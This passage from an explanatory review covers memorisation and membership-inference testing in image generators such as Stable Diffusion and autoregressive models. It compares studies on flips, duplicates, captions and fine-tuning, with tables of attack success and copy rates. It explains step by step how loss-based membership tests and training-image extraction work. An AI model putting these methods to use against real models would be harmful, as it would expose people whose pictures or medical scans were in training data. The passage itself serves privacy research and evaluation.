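The method mainly helps when ordinary augmentation is off. In the same set-up, doubling dropout improved FID from 4.05 to 3.13, adding weight decay also gave 3.13, and Score Augmentation gave 2.35. Ordinary augmentation with settings gave 2.07, and combining it with Score Augmentation gave 2.05. (Dropout was on in these runs and weight decay was off except where they tested it. The description of the experiments does not mention weight averaging.)

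Hou and colleagues infer overfitting from FID rather than by counting copies. FID first improved and then worsened without augmentation, but kept improving with their method, Score Augmentation. Their runs on the full collection lasted about 2,000 epochs, while Gu and colleagues found no copies on the same collection after 12,000 epochs without augmentation. So the problem Score Augmentation solved there was probably not the copying of whole pictures.

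### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the comparisons that changed the augmentation and measured copying or closeness to the training data. The rows use different units and tests, so averaging them would be meaningless.

| Study and data | Alteration | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues (2023), heart scans | not named | training scans copied, judged by eye | 59% → 41% |
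| Dar and colleagues (2025), four kinds of scan | flips and small rotations | training scans copied, contrastive test | 8% to 83% fewer |
| Guan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | random alterations of pictures at risk, added to two other measures | copies among 65,536 outputs | 117 → 81 |
| Guan and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | the same | similarity reached by the closest 5% of outputs | 0.393 → 0.350 |
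| Guan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | noise | copies among 65,536 outputs | 465 → 593, with very poor pictures |
| Zeng and colleagues, network weights | noise | average distance to the nearest training network | 7.03 → 3.24, so closer |
| Zeng and colleagues, network weights | reordered neurons | shapes judged by eye | no meaningful output |

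## How far does leaving out augmentation inflate membership tests?

In a membership test, someone who already has a picture feeds it to a model and guesses from the result whether the model trained on it. The guess can be correct even if the model never generates a copy of the picture, and a correct guess can itself do harm. He, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* that if a hospital trains a model on its patients' scans, a correct guess reveals that a person was once a patient there.

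### How a loss-based test works

Most tests rely on the network making smaller errors on pictures it trained on. The simplest one has four steps:

1. Add noise of a chosen strength to the picture.
2. Run the network on the noisy picture and record its squared error.
3. Repeat this with fresh noise and average the errors.
4. Guess that the picture was in the training set if the average is below a threshold.

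The noise has to be moderate, because all pictures are easy to denoise when the noise is very weak and hard when it is very strong.

One of the two numbers researchers usually report is AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training picture above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose three training pictures have errors of 1, 2 and 5, and three unseen ones have errors of 3, 4 and 6. The training picture has the smaller error in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 78%.

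The other number is based only on confident guesses. The researcher sets a threshold strict enough that the test wrongly flags only 1% of unseen pictures, then reports the share of training pictures it catches. Random guessing would also catch 1%. Even a good detection rate can mislead if few of the candidates were in the training set. Suppose a test catches 14% of training pictures at this threshold. If half of the candidates are training pictures, 93% of the flagged ones are too. If only one candidate in 100 is a training picture, about 12% of the flagged ones are.

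### Leakage without copying

Membership tests can succeed even when a model's output is about as close to unseen pictures as to its training pictures. In *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on half of CIFAR-10 and generated 25,000 pictures. The FID was 9.66 against the training half and 9.85 against the unseen half, yet their membership test had an AUC of 88.1%.

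Pictures that a model is more likely to copy can be harder to classify in a membership test. In 2023, researchers recovered 1,280 CIFAR-10 pictures from 16 diffusion models and also ran membership tests on models trained on random halves of that collection. The pictures they found hardest to classify as training or non-training pictures were all duplicates, which a model is more likely to copy. If two pictures are identical and only one was in the training half, the model makes the same error on both, so no test can tell them apart. The easiest pictures to classify looked unlike the rest of the collection.

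### The same training with and without flips

*Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, by Joseph and Hoshen, gives the clearest measurement of how flips affect membership tests. They trained diffusion models, once with horizontal flips and once without, on 50,000 pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and on 50,000 from the unlabelled part of STL-10, another collection of photographs. All pictures were 32 by 32 pixels, and the unseen pictures came from the same collections. Training lasted 1.6 million updates, or about 4,000 epochs, and they also tested the models halfway. They used 10% dropout and weight averaging, but do not mention random crops or weight decay.

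They used the loss test with 20 draws of noise, several published tests, and a stronger test of their own. Theirs deals with a weakness of the loss test, which is that some pictures are easier to denoise than others whether or not the network has seen them. It measures the error at three noise levels and calculates

score = log(middle error) − ½ × [log(error at more noise) + log(error at less noise)].

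A lower score suggests a training picture. Suppose a plain unseen picture has errors of 1, 2 and 4 at the three noise levels, while a detailed training picture has errors of 3, 4.8 and 12. The loss test at the middle level wrongly picks the unseen picture as the likelier training picture, because 2 is less than 4.8. The new score is log(2/2) = 0 for the unseen picture and log(4.8/6) = −0.22 for the training picture, so it ranks them correctly. If a picture is harder by the same factor at every level, that factor cancels, leaving a dip at the noise level where training on the picture helps most.

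| Collection | Epochs | Flips | Loss test: AUC | Loss test: caught at 1% false alarms | Stronger test: AUC | Stronger test: caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | about 2,000 | on | 55.85% | 1.57% | 62.07% | 2.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet | about 2,000 | off | 77.89% | 5.69% | 93.28% | 45.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet | about 4,000 | on | 64.37% | 2.93% | 78.63% | 12.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet | about 4,000 | off | 88.02% | 13.71% | 97.59% | 77.07% |
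| STL-10 | about 2,000 | on | 56.52% | 1.50% | 63.70% | 3.30% |
| STL-10 | about 2,000 | off | 78.72% | 4.88% | 93.39% | 38.23% |
| STL-10 | about 4,000 | on | 64.15% | 2.51% | 77.84% | 9.57% |
| STL-10 | about 4,000 | off | 87.63% | 10.04% | 96.98% | 56.91% |

Leaving out flips raised the AUC of the loss test by 22 to 24 percentage points in all four comparisons. The effect on confident guesses was larger: the stronger test identified 6 to 16 times as many training pictures when the model was trained without flips, and the factor was highest after the shorter training. No fixed correction can therefore convert a result obtained without flips into one for an ordinary model.

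Joseph and Hoshen say that earlier evaluations commonly trained for 4,000 epochs without flips. This set-up did little harm to comparisons between tests. The five tests they compared ranked in the same order by AUC with and without flips on Tiny ImageNet, and only two swapped places on STL-10. However, the amount of leakage did depend on flips. On Tiny ImageNet after 2,000 epochs, the loss test was useful without flips but little better than guessing with them.

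A wider range of alterations had a similar effect on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Joseph and Hoshen trained nine versions of a network, varying what it predicted and how training measured its error. They trained for 2,000 epochs without augmentation and 4,000 with the default augmentation from the 2022 code of Karras and colleagues. Although the augmented models had twice as long to memorise, the AUC of the loss test was 15 to 24 points lower for them in every pair. The models used weight averaging. Their description does not give a separate dropout setting or mention weight decay.

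### Do flips do more than double the data?

If flips act like doubled data, and memorisation time is proportional to the number of pictures, a model trained with flips should need twice as many updates to leak as much as one trained without them. Its results at 4,000 epochs should then match the other model's at 2,000. At those points, each model has trained about 2,000 times on each exact version of a picture.

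The membership tests performed better on models trained without flips. On Tiny ImageNet, the loss test's AUC was 64.37% after 4,000 epochs with flips and 77.89% after 2,000 epochs without them. The corresponding figures on STL-10 were 64.15% and 78.72%. The stronger test identified 12.27% of the Tiny ImageNet training pictures with flips and 45.92% without them.

Flips therefore slowed leakage by more than a factor of two. The size of the effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that the AUC without flips rose in a straight line from 50% at the start to 77.89% at 2,000 epochs. It would then have passed 64.37%, the AUC with flips at 4,000 epochs, after about 1,030 epochs, so flips would have slowed leakage almost fourfold. The real curve probably starts more gently, since the AUC with flips rose more between 2,000 and 4,000 epochs than in the first 2,000. That would put the factor between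 two and four.

This is surprising, because a mirror image should, if anything, count for less than a new photograph. But the prediction also rests on an assumption about time, which may be wrong. Gu and colleagues found that doubling the training set reduced copying even when the network saw each picture equally often. If membership leakage behaves the same way, flips could act exactly like doubled data and still produce the gap.

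A direct check would be to train one model on 25,000 pictures with flips and another on 50,000 different pictures without flips, for the same number of updates. The result would not depend on an assumption about how leakage grows over time.

Joseph and Hoshen also report only one training run per setting, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because the gap is large and appears in both collections. They measured membership leakage, which may develop at a different point in training from copying. Their description of the tests does not mention querying a candidate's mirror image. Testing only the original would be fair to the doubled-data idea, which treats the mirror image as a separate picture, but it could understate what someone can learn about a photograph by trying both versions.

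### What the 2023 evaluation already showed

Flip augmentation had already weakened a membership test by Duan and colleagues in 2023. The test uses the network's own estimates to move a picture along a fixed path to a moderate noise level. It then takes one step further and one step back, and measures how far the result is from the picture before those two steps. This distance tends to be smaller for training pictures. One version of the test compares the distance with a threshold, and another uses a second neural network to guess membership from the pixel-by-pixel difference.

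Their table of augmentations needs careful reading. Without augmentation, it lists an accuracy of 96.4% and an AUC of 91.2% for the threshold version, and these cannot both be right. With equal numbers of training and unseen pictures, an accuracy of 96.4% means that the share of training pictures caught exceeds the share of unseen pictures wrongly flagged by 92.8 points. AUC can never be lower than that difference. The Cutout row has the same problem, so the two columns were probably swapped in both rows. With the columns swapped back, the results on CIFAR-10 are:

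| Augmentation | Threshold version: AUC | Threshold version: accuracy | Neural network version: AUC | Neural network version: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 91.2% | 97.2% | 92.8% |
| Horizontal flips | 88.1% | 81.1% | 95.1% | 88.8% |
| Cutout (a random square blanked out) | 96.1% | 90.8% | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| RandAugment (random combinations of stronger alterations) | 53.0% | 53.3% | not tested | not tested |

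Flips lowered the threshold version's AUC by about 8 points but the neural network version's by only 2. Cutout barely changed the threshold version's AUC and raised the neural network version's. This may be because Cutout leaves most pixels in place, so the model still trains on most of the same picture each time. The paper says the models otherwise used default settings but doesn't list dropout or weight decay. In a separate comparison, weight averaging increased leakage somewhat.

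The main results in Duan and colleagues' 2023 paper include AUCs of 88.1% on STL-10 and 89.4% on Tiny ImageNet for the threshold version of the test. When Joseph and Hoshen ran this version on their own 4,000-epoch models, the AUCs were 68.12% and 66.37% with flips, and 90.86% and 90.60% without. On CIFAR-10, where Duan and colleagues trained their model with flips, the two papers' AUCs are almost identical, at 88.1% and 88.24%. The simplest explanation is that Duan and colleagues used flips on CIFAR-10 but not on the two larger datasets, though they do not report this in their paper.

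Training failed when stronger measures were used. The model trained with RandAugment generated badly distorted pictures. A second model, trained with a strong penalty on large weights (similar to weight decay), produced meaningless output. A third did not converge when noise was added to its updates to limit the influence of any one picture. The low AUC under RandAugment is therefore no evidence of protection, because a network that has not learned to denoise makes large errors on every picture.

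Guo, Han and Wu (2026), in *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing*, similarly write that augmentation and regularisation "only partially limit membership leakage" and may make training less stable. They explain that a network can overfit a picture at some noise levels while its average error on that picture looks normal, so a measure that restrains training as a whole can miss the overfitting. They propose withholding parts of the training set at the noise levels where those parts seem most at risk. Joseph and Hoshen's test supports the premise that overfitting can be concentrated at some noise levels, because it works by finding a dip in the error at a particular noise level.

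### Querying altered pictures too

Researchers who train without flips overstate how much ordinary models leak, but those who train with flips can understate it if their test ignores the mirror images. The network has trained on both versions of each picture, so its error on either one is evidence of whether the picture was in the training set.

The 2023 study of 16 CIFAR-10 models trained each one with flips on a random half of the pictures. Its description of the tests does not mention crops, dropout, weight decay or weight averaging. For each candidate picture, the researchers fitted one bell curve to the errors of the models that had seen it and another to the errors of those that had not, then checked which curve better explained the error of the model under test. Because both curves are for the same picture, its difficulty does not distort the result.

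With a single noisy query, this test correctly identified 7% of training pictures while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unseen ones. Averaging the error over several draws of noise and over the picture and its mirror image raised the share identified to 44%. Each change also helped on its own, so mirrored queries account for only part of the rise.

This test also finds much more leakage in models trained with flips. After about 2,560 epochs, it caught more than 95% of the training pictures at a 1% false-alarm rate. Joseph and Hoshen's stronger test caught 20.61% of the CIFAR-10 pictures in a model trained with flips for about 2,000 epochs. The gap is very large, although the models were not identical and training length matters a great deal. If the most powerful test already catches almost every picture in a model trained with flips, leaving flips out can hardly add to the leakage. The 22 to 24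 points measured on Tiny ImageNet and STL-10 come from a test that takes little compute and needs only one model.

With a good reference, a membership test can also succeed despite augmentation on a model fine-tuned on new pictures. Joseph and Hoshen fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 2,500 captioned photographs with crops, flips and weight averaging. They do not mention weight decay and give no dropout rate for the network. For each picture, they subtracted the original model's log error from the fine-tuned model's. With one draw of noise and no captions, the AUC was 99.88%, and the test caught 96.60% of the training pictures at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method requires access to the original model.

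For classifiers, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?*, argue that augmentation protects less than it seems to. A picture can influence the network only through the altered versions used in training, so the errors on all those versions give a tester at least as much information as the error on the original picture alone. Under an assumption about how training distributes the network's weights, they prove that the best test compares the average error over the versions with a threshold.

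They trained on CIFAR-10 with 3 or 10 altered versions of each picture, drawn from flips, crops, rotations, shifts, shears and Cutout. The table gives the accuracy of the tests, where guessing scores 50%:

| Classifier | Altered versions | Test on a single version | Test on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | none | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Small network | 3 | 82.2% | 90.3% |
| Deep network (110 layers) | none | 65.4% | 65.4% |
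| Deep network (110 layers) | 10 | 58.8% | 66.3% |
| Wide network | none | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Wide network | 10 | 61.9% | 68.9% |

Augmentation reduced leakage in all three networks when judged by a single version, but increased it when judged by the average. The paper refers to earlier publications for the full training settings of the deep and wide networks, and its own description of them does not mention dropout, weight decay or weight averaging.

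He and colleagues later got better results with a test that also used altered queries. They queried each classifier with ten altered versions of a candidate picture and trained a small network to guess from the outputs whether the candidate was in the training set. On CIFAR-10, this raised the test's accuracy from 63.6% to 67.8% against models trained with random crops and flips, and from 56.0% to 56.9% against models trained with RandAugment. Augmentation still protected the pictures. On CIFAR-100, the basic test was 97.5% accurate without augmentation, while the improved test reached 89.3% with crops and flips and 71.0% with RandAugment. They do not mention dropout, weight decay or weight averaging when describing this comparison.

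The number of augmented versions of each picture may explain the disagreement. Yu and colleagues used at most ten in the experiments above, and their tests became less accurate as the number grew. The crops and flips of He and colleagues give 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 versions, so the network sees each one less often and a tester can try only some of them. A diffusion model trained only with flips has two versions of each picture, which is closer to the number Yu and colleagues used for their classifiers, and a test that averages over both might find considerably more leakage than Joseph and Hoshen did. Joseph and Hoshen could check this on their existing models by doubling the number of queries.

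### Overlong training and mismatched pictures

*Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) identifies two faults in earlier evaluations, besides leaving out flips, that can inflate results. The first is training for too long. Many researchers test models trained on each picture hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a large generator may be trained on each picture only once or twice. The second is taking the unseen pictures from a different source than the training pictures. A test can then score well by recognising the source, without detecting whether a picture was used in training.

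Liang and You measured the second fault on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose training pictures come from LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. They ran three loss-based tests with unseen pictures from COCO, a separate collection of photographs, and again with unseen pictures from LAION:

| Test | AUC, unseen pictures from COCO | AUC, unseen pictures from LAION | Caught at 1% false alarms, COCO | Caught at 1% false alarms, LAION |
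|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI (the test of Duan and colleagues) | 69.9% | 52.3% | 28.9% | 1.3% |
| PIA | 76.2% | 53.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| PFAMI | 58.7% | 51.0% | 21.2% | 1.6% |

With matched pictures, all three tests performed close to chance. The generator was the same in both cases, so its augmentation and regularisation, which Liang and You do not discuss, cannot explain the change in performance.

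They confirmed the cause with an image classifier that never had access to the generator. They trained it to tell LAION pictures from COCO pictures, then tested it on new ones. It flagged 90.0% of the generator's training pictures and 11.6% of the pictures the generator had not seen. When both groups came from LAION, it flagged 45.9% and 39.4%, so it had learned little that separated them. Any proposed membership test should at least beat such a classifier.

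The three tests did no better on two other large generators that had trained for a single epoch, with AUCs between 49.8% and 51.8%. For one of these generators, the training and unseen pictures were random draws from the same collection of comics. A classifier trained on how each picture would change the network's weights did find a signal in Stable Diffusion. On new LAION pictures, one version flagged 70.2% of the training pictures, but it also wrongly flagged 27.0% of the unseen ones. Liang and You had set its threshold to wrongly flag at most 1% of the unseen pictures used for tuning.

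Overlong training and missing flips inflate membership tests more together than either does alone. The loss test had an AUC of 88.02% on the Tiny ImageNet model trained for 4,000 epochs without flips. Halving the training lowered this to 77.89%, and adding flips as well lowered it to 55.85%. Flips cause a different problem when a model trains for only one epoch, because about half of the pictures then appear in training only in mirrored form. A test that uses just the originals therefore checks those pictures in a version that was never used in training.

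Later work also found that the older tests do not carry over to large generators. *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) adds a filter to existing tests, but the filter had little effect on the original Stable Diffusion. The paper attributes this to the underlying tests having "completely failed" on that model. The unseen pictures in that experiment matched the LAION training pictures. For its small models, the paper lists 1.6 million updates on 50,000 pictures, the same as Joseph and Hoshen used.

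*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) proposes a newer kind of test, which looks for evidence in the link between pictures and text and needs only a generator's output. Its evaluation includes early versions of Stable Diffusion, tested with matched LAION pictures, as well as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and several closed generators. Joseph and Hoshen tried their own stronger test only on small models and on versions of Stable Diffusion further trained on a few hundred to 10,000 pictures, so their experiments don't show whether it would work in this setting.

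## Do these results hold for the image generators people use?

Most of the experiments so far used tiny pictures, small training sets and hundreds or thousands of passes through the data. Public generators learn from huge web collections of captioned pictures and may train on each picture only once or twice.

The table below compares two laboratory studies with two versions of Stable Diffusion. The details for version 1.4 (2022) come from two groups that searched it for copies. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, by Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, reports that it trained on more than 2 billion pictures and then on 600 million selected for quality, while Nasr and colleagues put its training set at 160 million. The details for version 3 come from *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which describes runs of 500,000 updates with 4,096 pictures each,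 or about 2 billion pictures in total.

| | Gu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Bonnaire and colleagues, faces | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 1,000 to 50,000 | 128 to 32,768 | 160 million to over 2 billion | not stated for these runs |
| Passes | up to 40,000 | about 150,000 before copying began, with 1,024 faces | not stated | about 2 if the set held a billion pictures |
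| Resolution | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 | 512 × 512 | 256 × 256, then higher |
| Text | none | none | captions | captions, half of them machine-written |
| Duplicates | some | not stated | many | removed before training |
| Flips and crops | off | off | random square crops; flips not stated | not stated |
| Dropout | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Weight decay | zero | not stated | not stated | not stated |
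| Weight averaging | on | off | not stated | not stated |

The difference in resolution is smaller than it looks, because Stable Diffusion works on compressed pictures. Version 3 turns the 196,608 values of a 256 by 256 colour picture into 16,384 numbers, about five times as many as in a CIFAR-10 picture. The experiments and Stable Diffusion differ far more in the number of training pictures and the number of passes over them.

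### Copies in the first public generators

Before turning to Stable Diffusion, Somepalli and colleagues trained small models using random flips and crops. They do not mention dropout, weight decay or weight averaging. The model trained on 300 CelebA faces copied training images, and the one trained on 3,000 did so only infrequently. A model trained on the whole collection produced similar faces but no exact copies. The researchers also found no significant copying in 100,000 pictures from a generator trained on ImageNet, which might suggest that a large training set is enough to prevent it.

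Stable Diffusion 1.4 did copy, although its training set was far larger. The researchers generated a picture from each of 9,000 random captions, drawn from 12 million of the training pictures, and searched those 12 million for matches. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5, the level above which they saw a significant amount of copying. No output matched the picture that its own caption came from. Some outputs copied only part of a picture. For example, prompts containing "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced one particular sofa about 20% of the time.

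Nasr and colleagues looked for nearly exact copies of whole pictures, and concentrated on the pictures most likely to yield them:

1. They found the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in the training set.
2. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each, 175 million in all.
3. They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 outputs were nearly identical.
4. They compared the flagged outputs with the training pictures.

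They found 94 copies within a pixel distance of 0.15, and 109 in total after adding copies they recognised by eye. Most of the copied pictures appeared at least 100 times in the training set. More than half showed a recognisable person.

They then tested Imagen, a larger generator that was not public, and recovered 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated training pictures. They conclude that Imagen memorised significantly more than Stable Diffusion. However, the recovery rates, 2.3% for Imagen and 0.03% for Stable Diffusion, are not comparable, because Stable Diffusion was tested on its 350,000 most-duplicated pictures, a less extreme group. In a fairer test, they recovered 3 of the 500 most unusual training pictures from Imagen and none of the 10,000 most unusual from Stable Diffusion. This also suggests that Imagen memorised more, though it rests on only three pictures.

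### How the choice of prompts changes the rate

A generator that takes prompts has no single rate of copying. The rate in any test is

rate = q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + …

where qᵢ is the share of the test made up by prompt i, and cᵢ is the share of that prompt's outputs that are copies. Suppose 100 prompts produce copies half of the time and no other prompt ever does. A test of just those prompts gives a rate of 50%. If they make up one in 10,000 of the prompts that users write, users get copies 0.005% of the time.

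Using training captions as prompts probably overstates the rate of copying, because captions can contain phrases that the model associates with a particular picture. To estimate the rate for ordinary users, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, ran 100,000 user prompts from a public collection through Stable Diffusion 2.1. They compared the outputs with about 400 million training pictures. About 1.2% of the outputs had a similarity above 0.5 to a training picture.

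The fall from 1.88% to 1.2% does not measure the effect of the prompts, because the training set and the search also changed. The developers of version 2.1 had removed duplicates from its training set, which should lower the rate, but the second search covered over 30 times as many pictures, which should raise it. Some of the 1,200 matches were false, often because the output had a simple texture. Measuring the effect of the prompts would require running both kinds through one model and searching the same pictures.

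A study of shopping pictures gives a better idea of how large the bias can be. Many online shops paste different designs on to the same photograph of a T-shirt or a rug, so a web collection contains many pictures that are identical except for the design. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, looked for copies of such photographs, called templates, in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their prompts combined 108 product phrases, such as "unisex t-shirt", with short descriptions such as "floral". Forty-three of the phrases produced 67 templates, some showing real people.

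They then searched 1.8 million prompts written by Stable Diffusion users and found 818 that contained one of their phrases. They tested 15 of these, chosen for being short, and 7 (47%) produced a copied template. If the same share of all 818 did so, about one in 4,700 user prompts, or 0.02%, would produce a copy. This estimate is rough. Short prompts may trigger copies more easily than long ones, which would make it too high, but it also leaves out copies triggered by phrases the researchers did not know about.

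### What is known about newer generators

Exact copies have become rarer as developers have learned to remove duplicates from training data. In tests for Stable Diffusion 3, removing duplicates cut the number of suspected copies to a fifth. A suspected copy was again a group of at least 10 nearly identical outputs. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) also describes exact copying as much rarer in newer models trained without duplicates. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, many prompts that earlier work listed as causing copies now produce images with low similarity to the originals.

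A web collection can contain mirrored and cropped copies of a photograph even if the developer never switches augmentation on, and these copies are hard to remove. *MONET* (2026), an open training set of 111.5 million pictures, was first filtered using a short numerical fingerprint of each picture. This method finds copies that differ in compression or size, but it is unreliable for mirrored or cropped ones. Comparing SSCD copy-detection features as well removed another 5.22 million pictures.

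For HiDream-O1-Image, a public generator from 2026, the developers removed about 20% of the candidate pictures, partly to reduce memorisation. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reports that they sorted the pictures into 16,000 groups by their SSCD features and searched for duplicates within each group. Searching within groups keeps the computation manageable, but two near-duplicates that land in different groups both stay in the set.

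Newer generators still copy templates. Yarkoni and colleagues took phrases that had triggered copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney 6.1. They found copied elements in the output of all three, though fewer than in older models. They did not report a rate. Because they chose the phrases for an older model, they would have missed any that trigger copying only in the new ones. Midjourney has not disclosed its training set, so nobody outside the company can check its output against it.

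Much recent research still uses old models. *Broken Memories* (2026), for example, tests a way to detect and reduce copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, using lists of 500 or 219 prompts already known to cause copies. Such lists are useful for comparing remedies, but they cannot show how often ordinary users get copies. None of these studies measures that rate for a 2025 or 2026 generator.

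### Generators that do not use diffusion

Autoregressive image generators turn a picture into a sequence of codes and predict the codes in order, much as a language model predicts words. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, tested published generators of this type trained on ImageNet. From each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they chose the five training pictures whose codes the model predicted best. They gave the model the first part of each picture's codes, let it generate the rest, and counted the result as a copy if its SSCD similarity to the original was at least 0.75.

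Researchers recovered 698 training pictures from VAR-d30 (2.1 billion parameters), 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H, but none from smaller versions of these models. The same procedure produced no false matches on pictures the models had not trained on, so the recovered pictures were not just plausible completions. The description of the tests does not cover whether the models were trained with flips, crops, dropout, weight decay or weight averaging.

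Comparing the 698 pictures with the 109 from Stable Diffusion does not show that autoregressive generators copy more, because Kowalczuk and colleagues already had each picture and supplied part of it, whereas a user of Stable Diffusion supplies only words. Their membership tests are better evidence of a difference. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they identified 94.57% of VAR-d30's training pictures, compared with at most 6.38% for the diffusion models in their comparison. The tests differed between the two types, but when the researchers used one simple loss test on all the models, it did better than guessing only on the autoregressive ones.

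### Fine-tuning on a few hundred pictures

People who fine-tune a public generator (train it further on their own pictures) come closest to the conditions in the controlled experiments, because they may use only a few hundred pictures and train on each one many times.

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures from ten ImageNet classes, at 256 by 256 pixels. They switched off all augmentation, including flips and crops, used very weak weight decay (0.000001) and weight averaging, and do not mention dropout. Either every picture had the caption "a picture", or the caption also named the class. They generated 10,000 pictures from each model with the same captions:

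| Training pictures | Passes | Copies, one shared caption | Copies, class captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,000 | 21.95% | 46.89% |
| 500 | 800 | 20.63% | 38.79% |
| 800 | 500 | 7.30% | 20.46% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 2.85% | 10.67% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.06% | 0.21% |

Earlier training on a huge collection therefore did not prevent the model from copying the new pictures. Class captions also increased copying, as class labels had on CIFAR-10. The effect of set size is less clear, because every run stopped after 400,000 pictures, counting repeats. The model with 400 pictures trained on each of them five times as often as the model with 2,000, so set size and repetition changed together.

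The design can test whether adding flips reduces copying as much as doubling the number of pictures, because every run had the same number of updates. If it does, adding flips to the run with 400 pictures should lower copying to about the rates seen with 800 pictures, from 21.95% to about 7% with the shared caption and from 46.89% to about 20% with class captions.

Copying was much rarer with low-rank fine-tuning, often called LoRA. This method freezes the original weights and trains a correction to them. For a layer with a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of weights, the correction is the product of a 1,000 by r matrix and an r by 1,000 matrix, where r is the rank. At rank 16, the method trains 32,000 numbers instead of a million. With 400 pictures and class captions, 5.22% of outputs were copies at rank 256 and 8.77% at rank 1,024. The learning rate was three times as high as in full fine-tuning,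 so the number of trainable weights was not the only difference.

Somepalli and colleagues used fine-tuning to separate the effect of duplicate pictures from that of duplicate captions. They trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 captioned web pictures for 100,000 updates of 16 pictures each, or about 160 passes. Weight decay was 0.01, and they do not mention flips, crops, dropout or weight averaging. For each model, they report the similarity that the most similar 5% of outputs reached or exceeded:

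| Training set | Original captions | 20 extra captions per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No added duplicates | 0.638 | 0.420 |
| Some pictures 5 times as likely to appear, with varied captions | 0.576 | 0.470 |
| Some pictures 5 times as likely to appear, with the same caption | 0.663 | 0.470 |

(In the second row, the pictures with added duplicates already had varied captions in both columns.)

Repeating a picture with the same caption raised the similarity slightly, but repeating it with varied captions lowered the similarity. The researchers compare a caption to a key that retrieves a picture from the model's memory. When a picture has several captions, the network trains less often on the link between each caption and the picture. However, they generated the test pictures from captions of the kind used in training, so other prompts might still retrieve the picture.

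In another experiment, the researchers compared four types of caption: one caption shared by all pictures, a class caption, a machine-written description and six random words. Generated pictures were least similar to the training pictures with the shared caption and most similar with the descriptions. Random words led to less similarity than the descriptions, although each picture had its own set. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a unique random label for each picture led to almost complete copying. One possible reason for the difference is that the part of the model that processes captions was frozen. When the researchers trained it too, similarity rose markedly for the descriptions and the random words.

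### Which results carry over

The effect of repetition should be the most likely to hold for public generators, because a repeated picture accounts for more of the training error than a picture that appears once, whatever the size of the training set. Public generators do show this effect. Somepalli and colleagues found about 50 pictures that each appeared at least 250 times in a small part of Stable Diffusion's web collection. Version 1.4 copied some of them, but only those whose duplicates also had similar captions. Version 2.1, trained after duplicates had been removed, copied almost none.

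The number of repetitions needed for copying in small experiments does not carry over to the image generators people use. López Amado and colleagues saw copies on CIFAR-10 when a picture appeared about eight times, but a model of that kind trains for about 1,000 passes over its data, so the picture is used in training about 8,000 times. A picture that appears 100 times in a set used for two passes is used only 200 times. The figure of 100 appearances is not a threshold for Stable Diffusion either, because Nasr and colleagues searched mainly among heavily duplicated pictures.

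The effect of labels and captions should also hold for these generators, at least in direction, because a distinctive phrase can single out a few pictures in a collection of any size. The fine-tuning results and the shopping phrases both fit this explanation.

There is less evidence about augmentation. No study described here compared a large public generator trained with flips to one trained without them, so the size of any effect is unknown. Flips add versions to a large set just as they do to a small one, so they should reduce copying there too. But a picture that appears once in a set used for only one or two passes is unlikely to be copied anyway, so flips should mainly reduce the copying of duplicated pictures.

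Thresholds for set size and training time probably do not apply to public generators, because they depend on the network, the resolution and the training method. Bonnaire and colleagues' face model needed about 150,000 passes through 1,024 pictures before it began to copy, whereas Stable Diffusion copied after at most 400 passes through 1,000. Memorisation percentages probably do not apply either. A laboratory model without captions draws from its whole small training set, so its memorisation ratio describes a typical output. In a public generator, most copies seem to come from a few repeated pictures and certain prompts, so an average over all outputs does not show how often those pictures and prompts lead to copying.

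### Why the difference matters in copyright disputes

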